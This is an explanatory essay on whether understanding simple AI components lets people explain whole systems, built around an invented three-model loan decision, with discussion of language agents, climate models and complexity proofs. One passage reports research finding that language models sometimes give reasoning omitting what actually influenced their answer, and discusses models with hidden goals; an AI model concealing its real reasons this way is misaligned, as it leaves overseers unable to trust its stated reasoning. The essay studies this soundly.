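# How interpretable components affect the explainability of larger AI systems

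## Interpretable components, whole systems and adequate explanations

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems consist of several parts working together, and designers sometimes keep each part simple enough for a person to understand. A bank may combine two points-based scores with a short list of rules. A software company may have each agent in a team write out its reasoning, where an agent is a language model set up to plan, use tools and act over many steps. Designers hope that people who understand the parts can then explain why the whole system did what it did. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to help people understand the reasons behind AI outputs, developed most of their methods for one model at a time. Systems made of many parts raise the further question of when understanding the parts lets people explain the whole.

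### A loan decision with three models in it

A bank considering a loan application buys a fraud score from one company and a credit score from another, and feeds both into its own model along with the applicant's income and debts. A loan officer passes the result to the applicant. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) simulated this arrangement with real credit data in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They divided 22 facts about each borrower among a fraud model, a credit model and a bank model, as though three firms held them. Their models were hard to follow because one was a neural network and each of the other two combined many decision trees. Suppose instead that all three were as simple as such models get. With invented numbers, they might look like this.

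The credit company uses a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. The score starts at 600, rises by 4 for every year since the applicant opened their first account, and falls by 45 for every payment missed in the past two years. An applicant with five years of history and two missed payments gets 600 + 20 − 90 = 530.

The fraud company uses a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a branching series of yes-or-no questions. An applicant who hasn't moved in the past 90 days scores 10. One who has scores 30 if the phone number on file matches the new address and 80 if it doesn't.

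The bank's model is another tree. It rejects applicants with a fraud score above 60, then those with a credit score below 560, then those whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income, and approves the rest.

Each of these models is a component, meaning one model, rule or agent inside a larger system. Each is also interpretable, because a suitably trained person can follow its working from input to output. The type of model does not guarantee this. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) compares a linear model of five inputs, which a reader can understand as five factors that add up, with one of 10,000 inputs. The larger model's inputs also add up, and each weight is just as easy to look up, but knowing this gives most readers no idea of which inputs matter or why the model made a particular prediction. Sorting the inputs into meaningful groups might help, if such groups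 exist.

A pipeline runs components in series, with each taking the output of an earlier one as input. An ensemble runs components in parallel and combines their outputs, for instance by majority vote. The loan system is both, as Chen and colleagues note of their own version, because the two scoring models run in parallel and the bank's model combines their scores. The interface between two components consists of what one passes to the other and the rules for passing it. In the loan system the interface is narrow, since the fraud company sends a number but not the reason for it.

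That narrowness matters when the bank refuses someone. Suppose the applicant with the credit score of 530 has just moved, and the phone number on file still belongs to the old address. This raises the fraud score to 80, and the bank's tree refuses the loan at its first test. The officer can truthfully tell the applicant that the fraud score was above the limit, but neither of them learns about the phone number. Chen and colleagues point to the same obstacle. An explanation of the bank's model alone shows that the two scores matter, but not the facts behind them, which other firms hold. Their remedy passes numerical shares of the result back along the chain. Even if the applicant found out about the phone record and corrected it, the fraud score would drop to 30 and the tree would refuse the loan at the next test, because 530 is below 560. The officer's explanation correctly describes the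 path through the tree, but acting on it would not get the applicant a loan.

Composition, the way components are joined, therefore needs its own explanation. Merry and colleagues give the example of a medical model in which one part computes a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure. A reader who understands both parts still does not know whether the model adds the two risks, multiplies them or does something else. The difference matters in practice in lending. According to Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, identifying the inputs responsible for a refusal is straightforward when a model simply adds up their effects, but not when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Such interactions cause difficulty even in otherwise linear models.

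The whole system includes the three models, the connections between them, and the people, rules and organisations that turn outputs into actions. In the loan system, these include the officer, the manager who set the limit at 60, the contracts with the scoring companies and the staff who handle complaints. Engineers call this a sociotechnical system because its behaviour depends on both its technology and the people and institutions using it. *The Systems Engineering Approach in Times of Large Language Models* (Cabrera, Schooling and colleagues, 2024) describes the social and technical sides as separate but interdependent, and traces problems of interpretability and accountability partly to unclear responsibilities among components. For example, someone has to be responsible for noticing that the phone records are out of date, but that responsibility could lie with the fraud company or the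 bank, or not be assigned to anyone.

*Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) uses an imaginary case to show how the reason for an outcome can lie outside every model. A software seller named Aziz uses a pricing tool that recommends a price and lists the main factors behind it, such as sales quotas, costs and what other clients pay. He bids at that price, and the client finds it too high and walks out. The list of factors may have been accurate, but Aziz did not know that more than 65 per cent of his colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendation, or that a director had sold at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. An imaginary case establishes only that such gaps in an explanation are possible, and field research is needed to find out how often they occur.

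### Three questions about one refusal

An applicant who asks "why did you turn me down?" may want to know any of three things, which discussions of explainable AI often fail to distinguish.

The weights and the branches of the trees show how each component works for all applicants. Explaining why the whole system produced this result requires tracing one case through every component and every person who handled it, from the move and the old phone number to the score of 80, the limit of 60, and the officer who did not or could not overrule the model. Explaining why the organisation set the system up this way requires information that is not in the weights or the trees, such as why the limit is 60, why the bank buys a fraud score at all, and why it lets a mismatched phone number count for so much.

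Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, give the fullest treatment of the question about the organisation, which they phrase as "Why are these the rules?" They too use credit scoring as their example. A lender might want to minimise defaults, maximise profit, or reach people whom other lenders overlook, and each aim leads to a different model, such as one that predicts default or one that predicts profit per applicant. The lender must also choose how to use the predictions. One lender may automatically reject everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50 per cent. A local credit union with the same model may send everyone between 40 and 60 per cent to a loan officer. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find people in poorly served neighbourhoods who will accept a high interest rate. Selbst and Barocas observe that one can condemn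 that practice without looking at the model.

Selbst and Barocas propose documentation as the remedy. They imagine a lawsuit over a credit model that uses social media data and rejects a disproportionate number of Black applicants. Asked in court why social media should be relevant to repaying a loan, the engineer can only reply that the two are correlated in the data. The firm's records might contain a better answer. They might show, for example, that the developers compared two versions of the model, and that the racial disparity was smaller in the one that drew on social media. Inspecting the finished model would not reveal this. Selbst and Barocas do not claim that such a record would settle whether the model is acceptable, and they expect some models to be hard to judge even with full documentation.

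The answers are also independent in that a component can be fully explained and still be bad. As Merry and colleagues point out, a fully explainable model can be wrong about the world. The fraud tree is a fair example if most people with an old phone number have simply moved house.

### Who needs the explanation

Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that a computing system is opaque only to a particular person, who lacks the knowledge needed for a particular purpose. Merry and colleagues build the same idea into their definition, under which an explanation always has an audience, a language and a purpose. They count a model as explainable if some explanation of it is accurate, understandable to that audience and good enough for that purpose.

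*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the possible audiences into six roles and includes a loan application among its examples. The roles apply to the three-model system roughly as follows.

| Role | In the loan system | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Developers at the bank and the scoring companies | How the models turn inputs into outputs, so as to improve them |
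| Operator | Staff who enter data and pass on results | What to enter and what the output means |
| Executor | Staff who decide, or who set the policy for deciding | Whether relying on the output makes for a good decision |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why the bank refused, and how to challenge or change that |
| Data-subject | Past borrowers whose records trained the models | What the models do with their data |
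| Examiner | Auditors, regulators, an ombudsman | Whether past decisions followed the rules |

The explanation a loan officer needs depends on whether the officer can overrule the decision. Tomsett and colleagues treat customer-facing staff as operators, who only communicate a decision, and the senior staff who settled its logic as executors. In the credit union that Selbst and Barocas describe, however, the officer decides borderline cases and is therefore an executor. An officer who only relays a refusal can manage with "the fraud score was above the limit" and an address for complaints. An officer who may overrule it has to know that a recent move and an old phone number are enough to produce a fraud score of 80. Otherwise the officer cannot tell a thief from an applicant who has just moved.

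Applicants have other concerns. The 2018 paper *Explaining Explanations in AI* gives "Am I being treated fairly?" and what to do differently next time as typical questions from the person a decision affects. A developer who wants to repair the fraud tree needs to see its branches and many cases it got wrong. For audits, Tomsett and colleagues require that an examiner be able to recover the explanation as it stood at the time of the decision, which is burdensome if the models keep changing. With three firms involved, each would have to keep old versions of its models.

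These needs can also conflict. Both the applicant and a fraudster would like to know exactly how to get a lower fraud score. Tomsett and colleagues mention lenders' fear that applicants who understand a system too well will game it, and suggest that owners may grant different roles different levels of access.

Roles are only a rough guide to needs. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that role-based schemes mix up what people know with what they want. A doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a medical model but need quite different explanations, while some people in nearly every role want to check a model for bias. Needs also change as people get used to a system. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe a person's knowledge separately from their goals. The objection is a good one, and it suggests that an explanation is adequate for a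 given audience if it lets them do what they need to do, such as contest a decision, repair a fault or assign responsibility.

Designers have started to plan for several audiences at once. *X-SYS* (2026) describes an architecture in which separate services produce, coordinate and present explanations to different users. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) tailors explanations at each stage of data analysis to domain experts, data analysts and data scientists. These groups leave out people affected by a system's decisions, such as someone turned down for a loan. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) argues more broadly that explanations need other qualities besides simplicity and a focus on one prediction, because institutions and values also shape these systems.

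### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Authors define "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, report that writers often use the terms interchangeably, and that those who distinguish them usually use interpretability for a person's ability to understand a model and explainability for the techniques that make this possible. For Tomsett and colleagues, explainability is the degree to which a system can clarify the causes of its outputs, and interpretability is the degree to which someone gains and can use that information. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, treats interpretability as a property of explanations, not of systems.

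From here on, "interpretable" describes a component, in the sense given above, and "explainable" describes a whole system. A system is explainable if someone can give a true and usable answer to a "why did this happen?" question about it. As *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) holds, explainability is a human factor and not only a feature of the model. The loan system has three interpretable components, but whether it is explainable depends on who is asking and on what the three firms are willing to disclose.

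### What different kinds of evidence can test

Philosophical argument can show that two questions are distinct, or that an inference from parts to whole has a gap, but not how large the gap is in practice. Mathematical proof can settle whether explaining a combination of models is harder than explaining its members, but only for an exactly defined class of models and if one accepts the proof's definition of an explanation. Computational tests are narrower. A researcher removes the inputs that a method ranks as important and checks whether the output changes. This tests the explanation against the model, but not whether anyone could use the explanation.

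Testing how well explanations work for people requires studies with people. Experiments can give some participants a transparent model and others an opaque one, then compare how well they predict its outputs or catch its mistakes, usually on a simplified task with little at stake. With systems of agents, researchers can plant a fault and see whether an investigator can find the component and step that caused the failure, using a transcript of the agents' reasoning, messages, actions and results. Field studies, such as work with loan officers at a German bank, show how staff use explanations under ordinary work pressures, but it is harder to separate the effect of the explanation from other influences in the office.

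Public inquiries can compel documents and testimony, so they can uncover an organisation's reasons for building a system as it did. They are a poor guide to how often simple components lead to problems, because they examine systems that failed badly enough to prompt an inquiry. Courts and legislatures decide what explanation an organisation must give and to whom. Their decisions show what an institution will accept as an explanation, but an accepted explanation can be false or useless to the applicant.

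## The argument over whether understanding the parts yields understanding of the whole

Designers who keep each component simple assume that this makes the whole system easier to understand. Some writers agree, arguing that people who can follow the parts can find a fault, check the part responsible and replace it. Others argue that people can understand every part and every connection and still not understand the system. A third group thinks both sides overlook the people and institutions around the models, where the reason for an outcome often lies. Much of the disagreement is about how components connect.

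### The case for parts that people can follow

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against using black boxes for decisions such as bail and parole. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Many researchers accept such models and explain them by building a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that the imitation cannot be perfect, because if it were, it could replace the original. An imitation that agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases misrepresents it in the other 10 per cent, and a defendant can't tell which group their case falls into.

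An imitation may match the original model's outputs and still misrepresent how the original produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in their model, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, and that the journalists mistook a feature of their imitation for a feature of the original. An interpretable model removes this risk because people can read the model itself.

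Rudin also notes that judges have to combine the COMPAS score with whatever it leaves out. The score does not account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and could allow for it.

Staff who enter the data are part of the system too. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them at random, about 73 per cent of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). Rudin describes a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest equally well. With only two facts to enter, about 2 per cent of forms would contain an error at the same rate of mistyping.

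The best evidence in Rudin's paper that readable models help people repair a larger system comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms the team tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The significant improvements came from interpreting the results and going back to the data, where the team corrected errors and discovered false assumptions about where the data came from.

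Rudin would forbid black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless the organisation using them could prove that no interpretable model was similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would exclude black boxes from nearly all such decisions.

This is a strong case for preferring a readable model to an opaque one in the same role, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts and simple models predict about as well as complex ones. It does not address what happens when several readable models use one another's outputs. The applicant with the old phone number faced three models of the kind Rudin recommends, but an accurate explanation of the bank's decision tree did not show them how to get a loan.

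### When people can study the parts separately

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a condition under which knowing the parts of a system leads to understanding the whole. It calls a system complex if it has many parts that interact in a way that is not simple, which makes the behavior of the whole hard to infer even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. Some complex systems are still manageable because they are "nearly decomposable", with strong links inside each group of parts and weak links between groups. Each group behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only through some total or average.

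Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. For a given temperature difference, heat flows quickly between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, slowly between neighbours on opposite sides of a room wall, and not at all directly between cubicles that share no wall. In a table of these flow rates that lists each room's cubicles together, the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is small or zero. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room in hours but takes days to even out across the building. Once the rooms have evened out, one thermometer reading per room is enough to describe how temperatures across the building will change.

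Simon expected systems like this to be common because complex things evolve faster when they form in stages from stable parts. In his example, two watchmakers make watches of 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either adds a part, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. This reasoning does not cover systems that form in other ways, such as neural networks, whose training adjusts all the weights together.

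The loan system looks nearly decomposable because the fraud company's tree affects the bank's tree only through one number, much as a room affects its neighbours only through its average temperature. Anyone who knows the two scores and the applicant's income and debts can predict the decision. But the applicant wants to know where the fraud score of 80 came from, and the score doesn't show that, just as a room's average temperature doesn't show which cubicle has a heater. Weak links between components make the behaviour of the whole easier to predict, but they can also hide the facts behind a particular result from the person who needs them.

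### Components that communicate in plain language

An interface can reveal more if components exchange sentences instead of numbers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base part of an argument for safer AI on this idea in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They describe a language agent as a large language model together with files of ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, goals, plans and observations. A surrounding program determines how the model uses these files.

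Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory. The program records what the resident observes, has a language model score these memories for importance, and gives the important ones back to the model to plan the resident's next day. One resident, Sam Moore, started a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading other residents to vote for him. Anyone can read his goal and plan in the program's files to see why.

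The language model inside the agent remains opaque. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that the connections between human neurons are opaque too, yet people still explain one another's actions by beliefs and desires. On this account, a system can be explainable even if one of its components is opaque, as long as whatever that component contributes passes through text people can read.

That proviso is demanding, because a sentence in a file explains an action only if the program uses the sentence as its wording suggests. If a program did the opposite of every stored task, a file containing "do not write a poem" would lead to a poem. Someone reading the file would draw the wrong conclusion unless they also knew how the program worked. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on the program to determine the role of each sentence, so a reader needs to understand the program as well as the text.

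The sentences may also fail to reflect what influenced the language model. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes produced reasoning for an answer hinted at in the prompt without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody would give an agent biased prompts, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. They also argue that a language model that developed hidden goals would not know that its outputs drive an agent, and could pursue a long plan only by storing it in a memory that people can read.

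These replies fit the agents developers were building in 2023. Developers now train language models to work as agents, so the assumption that a model has no information about its role is much weaker. In a team, each agent's prompt also contains what other agents wrote, including their mistakes and hints. Only experiments on groups of agents can show how informative their written reasoning remains.

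### From transistors to a neural network

The simplest counterexample to the idea that understanding the parts yields understanding of the whole starts with a transistor, a switch in which a high voltage at one terminal lets current flow between two others and a low voltage stops it. An engineer who understands this can learn how transistors make up a processor and its memory, then how to write machine code for the processor, a compiler that translates a more convenient language into machine code, and a program in that language that trains a neural network. The engineer then understands every piece and every connection between the pieces, but may have no idea how the trained network does what it does.

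Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the same problem in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers can read every weight in a network exactly, compute its output for any input and alter any part, but it is still not obvious how to use this knowledge to understand what the network is doing.

A trained neural network is a counterexample to the claim that interpretable parts always make an interpretable whole, but it does not show that they never do. The hardware and software beneath it are evidence that they sometimes do. Engineers can explain how transistors combine into a processor, and programmers can explain how instructions combine into a compiler. Only the last step, the trained network, lacks such an explanation, and this is where people stop designing the connections. Engineers arranged the processor in layers that would make sense to whoever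 worked on the next layer, but nobody planned the network's intermediate steps.

Defenders of building from understandable parts cite semiconductor factories and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A factory has billions of components and the kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, yet teams of people understand both well enough to run and change them. The defenders conclude that keeping a large system understandable is an engineering task that people already know how to do when they choose to. Sceptics reply that people understand such systems only in outline, not well enough to guarantee how they will behave. Simon also suggested that people may see so many nearly decomposable systems partly because they fail to notice or understand other kinds. A list of large systems that people understand has the same bias, because it leaves out those they don't.

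The worry is most serious for plans that divide work into very small pieces, because the smaller the pieces, the more the explanation depends on how they fit together. An inspector could confirm that every logic gate in a computer was working properly while the program wiped the disk. A supervisor who approves thousands of tiny steps one at a time could similarly miss what the steps do together.

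Both sides accept that whether people can understand a system from its parts depends on the interfaces between those parts. If components affect one another in few and predictable ways, people can understand quite large systems made from them. The two sides disagree about which interfaces are good enough. People who expect long chains of humans or agents to stay understandable tend to trust ordinary language as an interface. Their critics point out that clients often fail to tell sellers what they want, even when both understand all the words.

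Fair components can also make an unfair whole, and components that look unfair on their own can belong to a fair one, according to research cited in *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024). For example, two hiring tests might each pass half of the men and half of the women who apply. If the same men pass both tests, but every woman who passes one fails the other, an employer who requires both will accept half of the men and none of the women. Examining either test alone would not reveal this, because it depends on whether the same people pass both.

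Fazelpour also describes combinations that favour Rudin's side. A model that is somewhat less accurate but easier to understand can lead to more accurate decisions overall, because the experts using it can better combine its output with their own knowledge.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are more sceptical in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network by working out what its neurons and circuits do. They compare this to forecasting the weather by tracking every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave almost everything out. The omissions tend to be rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that a network often behaves much the same when researchers remove whole layers, and infer that the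 organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

They advise starting with patterns across many neurons and working downwards. This approach could still explain the whole system, just as meteorologists explain storms. Their case rests partly on the disappointing results of particular methods up to May 2025, and better methods could weaken that part. The argument from size is weaker for a system with three small models, but the warning about rare cases still applies. For example, if a bank summarised its fraud model as "flags suspicious applications", the summary would leave out how the model treats a customer who moved house last month.

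### Climate models and the cost of interactions

Climate models fall between processors and neural networks, because people designed the parts but the parts interact heavily. A general circulation model simulates the atmosphere and oceans, with sub-models for processes such as cloud formation and turbulence. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to tell how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole. They call this ability analytic understanding.

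One reason they give is that the sub-models influence one another throughout a simulation, so scientists cannot treat its result as a combination of results computed separately. Another is that programmers add kludges, inelegant fixes that improve the model at the time but that nobody may fully understand. Later parts come to depend on these fixes, which makes them hard to remove. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds that kludging and parameter tuning are to some extent inevitable in complex simulations, and that they wear away the divisions between modules.

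O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that climate scientists do trace errors to components. At the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, a model gave surface temperatures that were too high when scientists supplied it with new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and identified the cloud components as the primary cause. Gleckler and colleagues (1995) examined 15 models and calculated that in some of them the ocean would carry heat the wrong way across much of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected the clouds, and when they used observations to correct the models' cloud effects and repeated the calculation, the heat no longer flowed the wrong way.

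Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that the clouds were at fault only in combination with everything else. O'Loughlin points out that they could give this answer to any diagnosis, so no evidence could count against their claim. O'Loughlin also explains the failures they cite in another way. Their examples come from projects that compared many models at once. One such project, which began in 1989, involved 31 modelling groups. The models differed in many ways, and knowledge of how each had developed stayed largely with the team that built it. The difficulty may have come as much from how the scientists had divided up their knowledge as from the code.

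O'Loughlin argues persuasively that diagnosis is possible. But locating one fault took 300 runs of a supercomputer model, which shows how much work interactions can add. In the ocean study, the researchers' knowledge of clouds suggested where to look, but they still had to put corrected clouds back into the calculation to see whether the error went away. A bank could rerun its three models 300 times in an afternoon, but it could not rerun what its loan officers and applicants did.

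Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, has listed the assumptions analysts make when they divide a system, study the pieces separately and combine the results. In her lecture slides, *UMich Aero Lecture*, she warns that these assumptions no longer hold. The invented cases below show how easily a loan system could violate each assumption.

| Assumption | How the loan system could violate it |
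|---|---|
| Each component operates independently | Both scoring companies buy addresses from the same supplier, so one outdated record distorts both scores |
| A component acts the same alone as in the whole | Staff check identity documents less carefully once they know that a fraud model will look at the application |
| There are no feedback loops or non-linear interactions | Each application lowers the applicant's credit score, so a refusal followed by a second attempt makes another refusal more likely |
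| Analysts can examine interactions two at a time | The bank orders a manual check only when three particular warnings coincide, so tests of any two never trigger it |

All three models could be simple enough to print on a card, but an analyst who read only the models would miss the violations, which arise from shared suppliers, staff habits and the bank's own procedures.

### Reasons that lie outside the models

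Leveson similarly argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that a good explanation of an accident goes beyond assigning blame and helps engineers learn about all the factors involved, including social and organisational structures.

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, make a similar case for machine learning. They call for "socio-structural" explanations, which show how institutions, laws and social norms contribute to a model's outputs. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. Her paper was original and thoughtful, but this doesn't explain her grade, because several students could have written such a paper and only one could get an A. The explanation has to include the teacher's rule and the fact that Mary's paper was the best. Similarly,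 if a bank could fund only 100 loans a week, an applicant's scores alone would not explain a refusal.

Smart and Kasirzadeh's main case is an algorithm that American hospitals used to allocate scarce care. Obermeyer and colleagues had found that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally in need. The algorithm predicted healthcare costs, which its designers treated as a measure of need. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute to unequal access to care and historical underinvestment. Black patients therefore had to be much sicker than white patients to qualify for the same help.

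According to Smart and Kasirzadeh, an explanation of the model alone would probably show that cost was important, but not why low costs did not mean good health. A simpler model would not have solved this. A short points table that predicted costs equally well would have had the same bias, and someone who read every line of it could still have missed the problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias to the use of cost as the prediction target and recommended a different target. That is a change to the model, so one could argue that the fault was in the model after all. But choosing a better target requires knowing why cost misrepresents the needs of some patients, and people learn that by studying hospitals and patients. A readable model still helps, because it lets an outsider see that cost is the target and ask about that choice.

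Smart and Kasirzadeh also invent a hiring model with an easily understood rule that deducts 0.1 from a candidate's score for each year of a long career break. In their example, 40 per cent of the women have such breaks, averaging 2.5 years, and 10 per cent of the men do, averaging one year. The average deduction across all candidates is therefore 0.1 for women and 0.01 for men. The rule fully explains each score, but explaining the tenfold difference between the averages requires knowing who usually takes time off to raise children. That knowledge also suggests other remedies, such as having a person review any candidate who ranks low mainly because of a break.

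Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that explanations of this kind have limits. The explanations require expertise in sociology that many developers lack, and they are not useful in every situation. They also include factual claims about society, which need their own evidence. Every decision also has causes far beyond the organisation, so someone has to decide how far to trace them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the boundary between a language model and the software around it, which they call a language model system. The model only produces probabilities for the next piece of text. The system selects the text and may add tools, automatic prompts or further models. "Though models may think, only systems behave," they write. Suppose a model assessing identical applications gives "approve" a probability of 60 per cent and "refuse" 40 per cent. Software that always picks the more probable word will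 approve every application, while software that picks at random according to the probabilities will refuse about four in ten. An explanation of the model accounts for the probabilities, but not for why one applicant was refused and an identical applicant was approved.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect explanations of single models to be least helpful for ensembles and systems with several agents, which they compare to markets and flocks of birds. They think researchers could still explain such systems by studying the causes of the whole system's behaviour step by step, and that mechanistic interpretability has concentrated on single models largely by historical accident.

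### Conditions that people can test

Argument alone cannot settle whether a particular system is more like the processor or the trained network, but it does identify some checkable conditions that make success more likely.

The components should have few interactions. One way to measure this, based on Simon's ε, is to change one component slightly and record how much the others change. Analysts can explain most results one component at a time if the effects stay small, but if the effects spread, they have to examine combinations, whose number grows rapidly with the number of components.

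Interfaces should be stable, so that a message keeps its meaning. Suppose the fraud company retrains its tree, and applicants who used to score 50 now score 70. The bank's limit of 60 then excludes people it used to let through, although the bank has changed nothing. The bank could detect this by sending the same test applications every month and comparing the scores.

There should also be no feedback, meaning that a component's output should not later become part of its input. Feedback is easy to miss because it often passes through people. If a refused applicant applies to three other lenders, and each application lowers their credit score, a diagram of the bank's software will not show the loop. To find it, the bank would have to track refused applicants' scores for several months.

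## Mathematical proofs about combinations of simple models

A shortcut sometimes spares an analyst most of the work of examining every combination of components. Mathematicians can prove whether such a shortcut exists for a given class of models and kind of explanation.

### Interpretability as computing time

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring how interpretable a type of model is by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about the model's decisions. In its example, a journal's software rejects a submitted paper. The editor could tell the author that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance, that the software rejects any paper of more than ten pages in a font smaller than 11 point, or that the journal accepts only one in 20 papers that do not cite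 it. Each reply answers a different question, and a model that makes one of these questions easy to answer may make another hard.

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. If an algorithm takes n² steps for n facts, doubling the number of facts quadruples the time. An algorithm that tries every combination of n yes-or-no facts takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra fact doubles the time, and 60 facts take about 10¹⁸ steps.

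The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence takes far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but this assumption, written P ≠ NP, is unproven. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers have considered a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The hardness results below still depend on P ≠ NP or similar assumptions.

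Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering the question for the first class belongs to a strictly easier complexity class. By this measure, decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks for all three of the editor's questions, and linear models are for two. Whether trees or linear models are more interpretable depends on the question.

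### Five questions about one decision

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used this definition to compare single models with ensembles. The paper studied five questions about a single decision, and the bank's tree can illustrate them. The tree refuses a loan if the fraud score is above 60, the credit score is below 560 or debts exceed 40 per cent of income. Suppose the applicant with the old phone number has a fraud score of 80, a credit score of 530 and low debts. Treating each test as a yes-or-no fact gives these answers.

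| Question | What it asks | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | Do these facts guarantee the result, whatever the other facts are? | The high fraud score does; the low debts do not |
| Smallest sufficient reason | What is the fewest facts that guarantee the result? | One, since either score is enough |
| Smallest change | What is the fewest facts that would have to differ to flip the result? | Two, the fraud score and the credit score |
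| Counting completions | With some facts fixed, what share of the possible values of the rest gives the same result? | With only the low debts fixed, three out of four |
| Shapley values | What is each fact's share in the result? | 1/12 for each score, −1/24 for the low debts |

The Shapley value is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its share in the output. Computing it means revealing the facts one at a time, noting how much each changes the probability of refusal, and averaging each fact's changes over every possible order. If each fact is equally likely to be true or false, the probability of refusal is 7/8 before any fact is revealed and 1 after all three are. The three shares add up to the difference, 1/8.

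The smallest change is what this applicant needed to know, but the officer's explanation gave only a sufficient reason.

A person can work out all five answers by hand for one small tree. Bassan and colleagues compared how the difficulty grows for large single models and for ensembles that take a majority or weighted vote.

| Question | One tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
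|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest change | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Harder | Easy | Harder |
| Counting completions | Easy | Hard to count | Hard to count | Hard to count |
| Shapley values | Easy | Hard to count | Hard to count | Hard to count |

"Easy" means solvable in polynomial time. "Hard" means as hard as the hardest problems in NP, where a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes" answer, or in coNP, where it can do so for a "no". "Harder" refers to Σ₂ᵖ, a class in which even checking a proposed answer can be hard. "Hard to count" refers to #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions, which researchers believe is even more difficult.

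The table shows that voting can turn easy questions into hard ones, and that some questions are hard even for a single readable tree. Suppose the applicant corrects the phone record and the fraud score falls to 30. The path through the bank's tree now includes two facts, an acceptable fraud score and a low credit score. The fraud score is unnecessary as a reason for refusal, because a higher one would also have led to refusal. A computer can quickly drop such facts one by one until all the remaining ones are necessary. But a different set of facts might give a shorter reason, and Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the shortest one is NP-hard even for a single tree.

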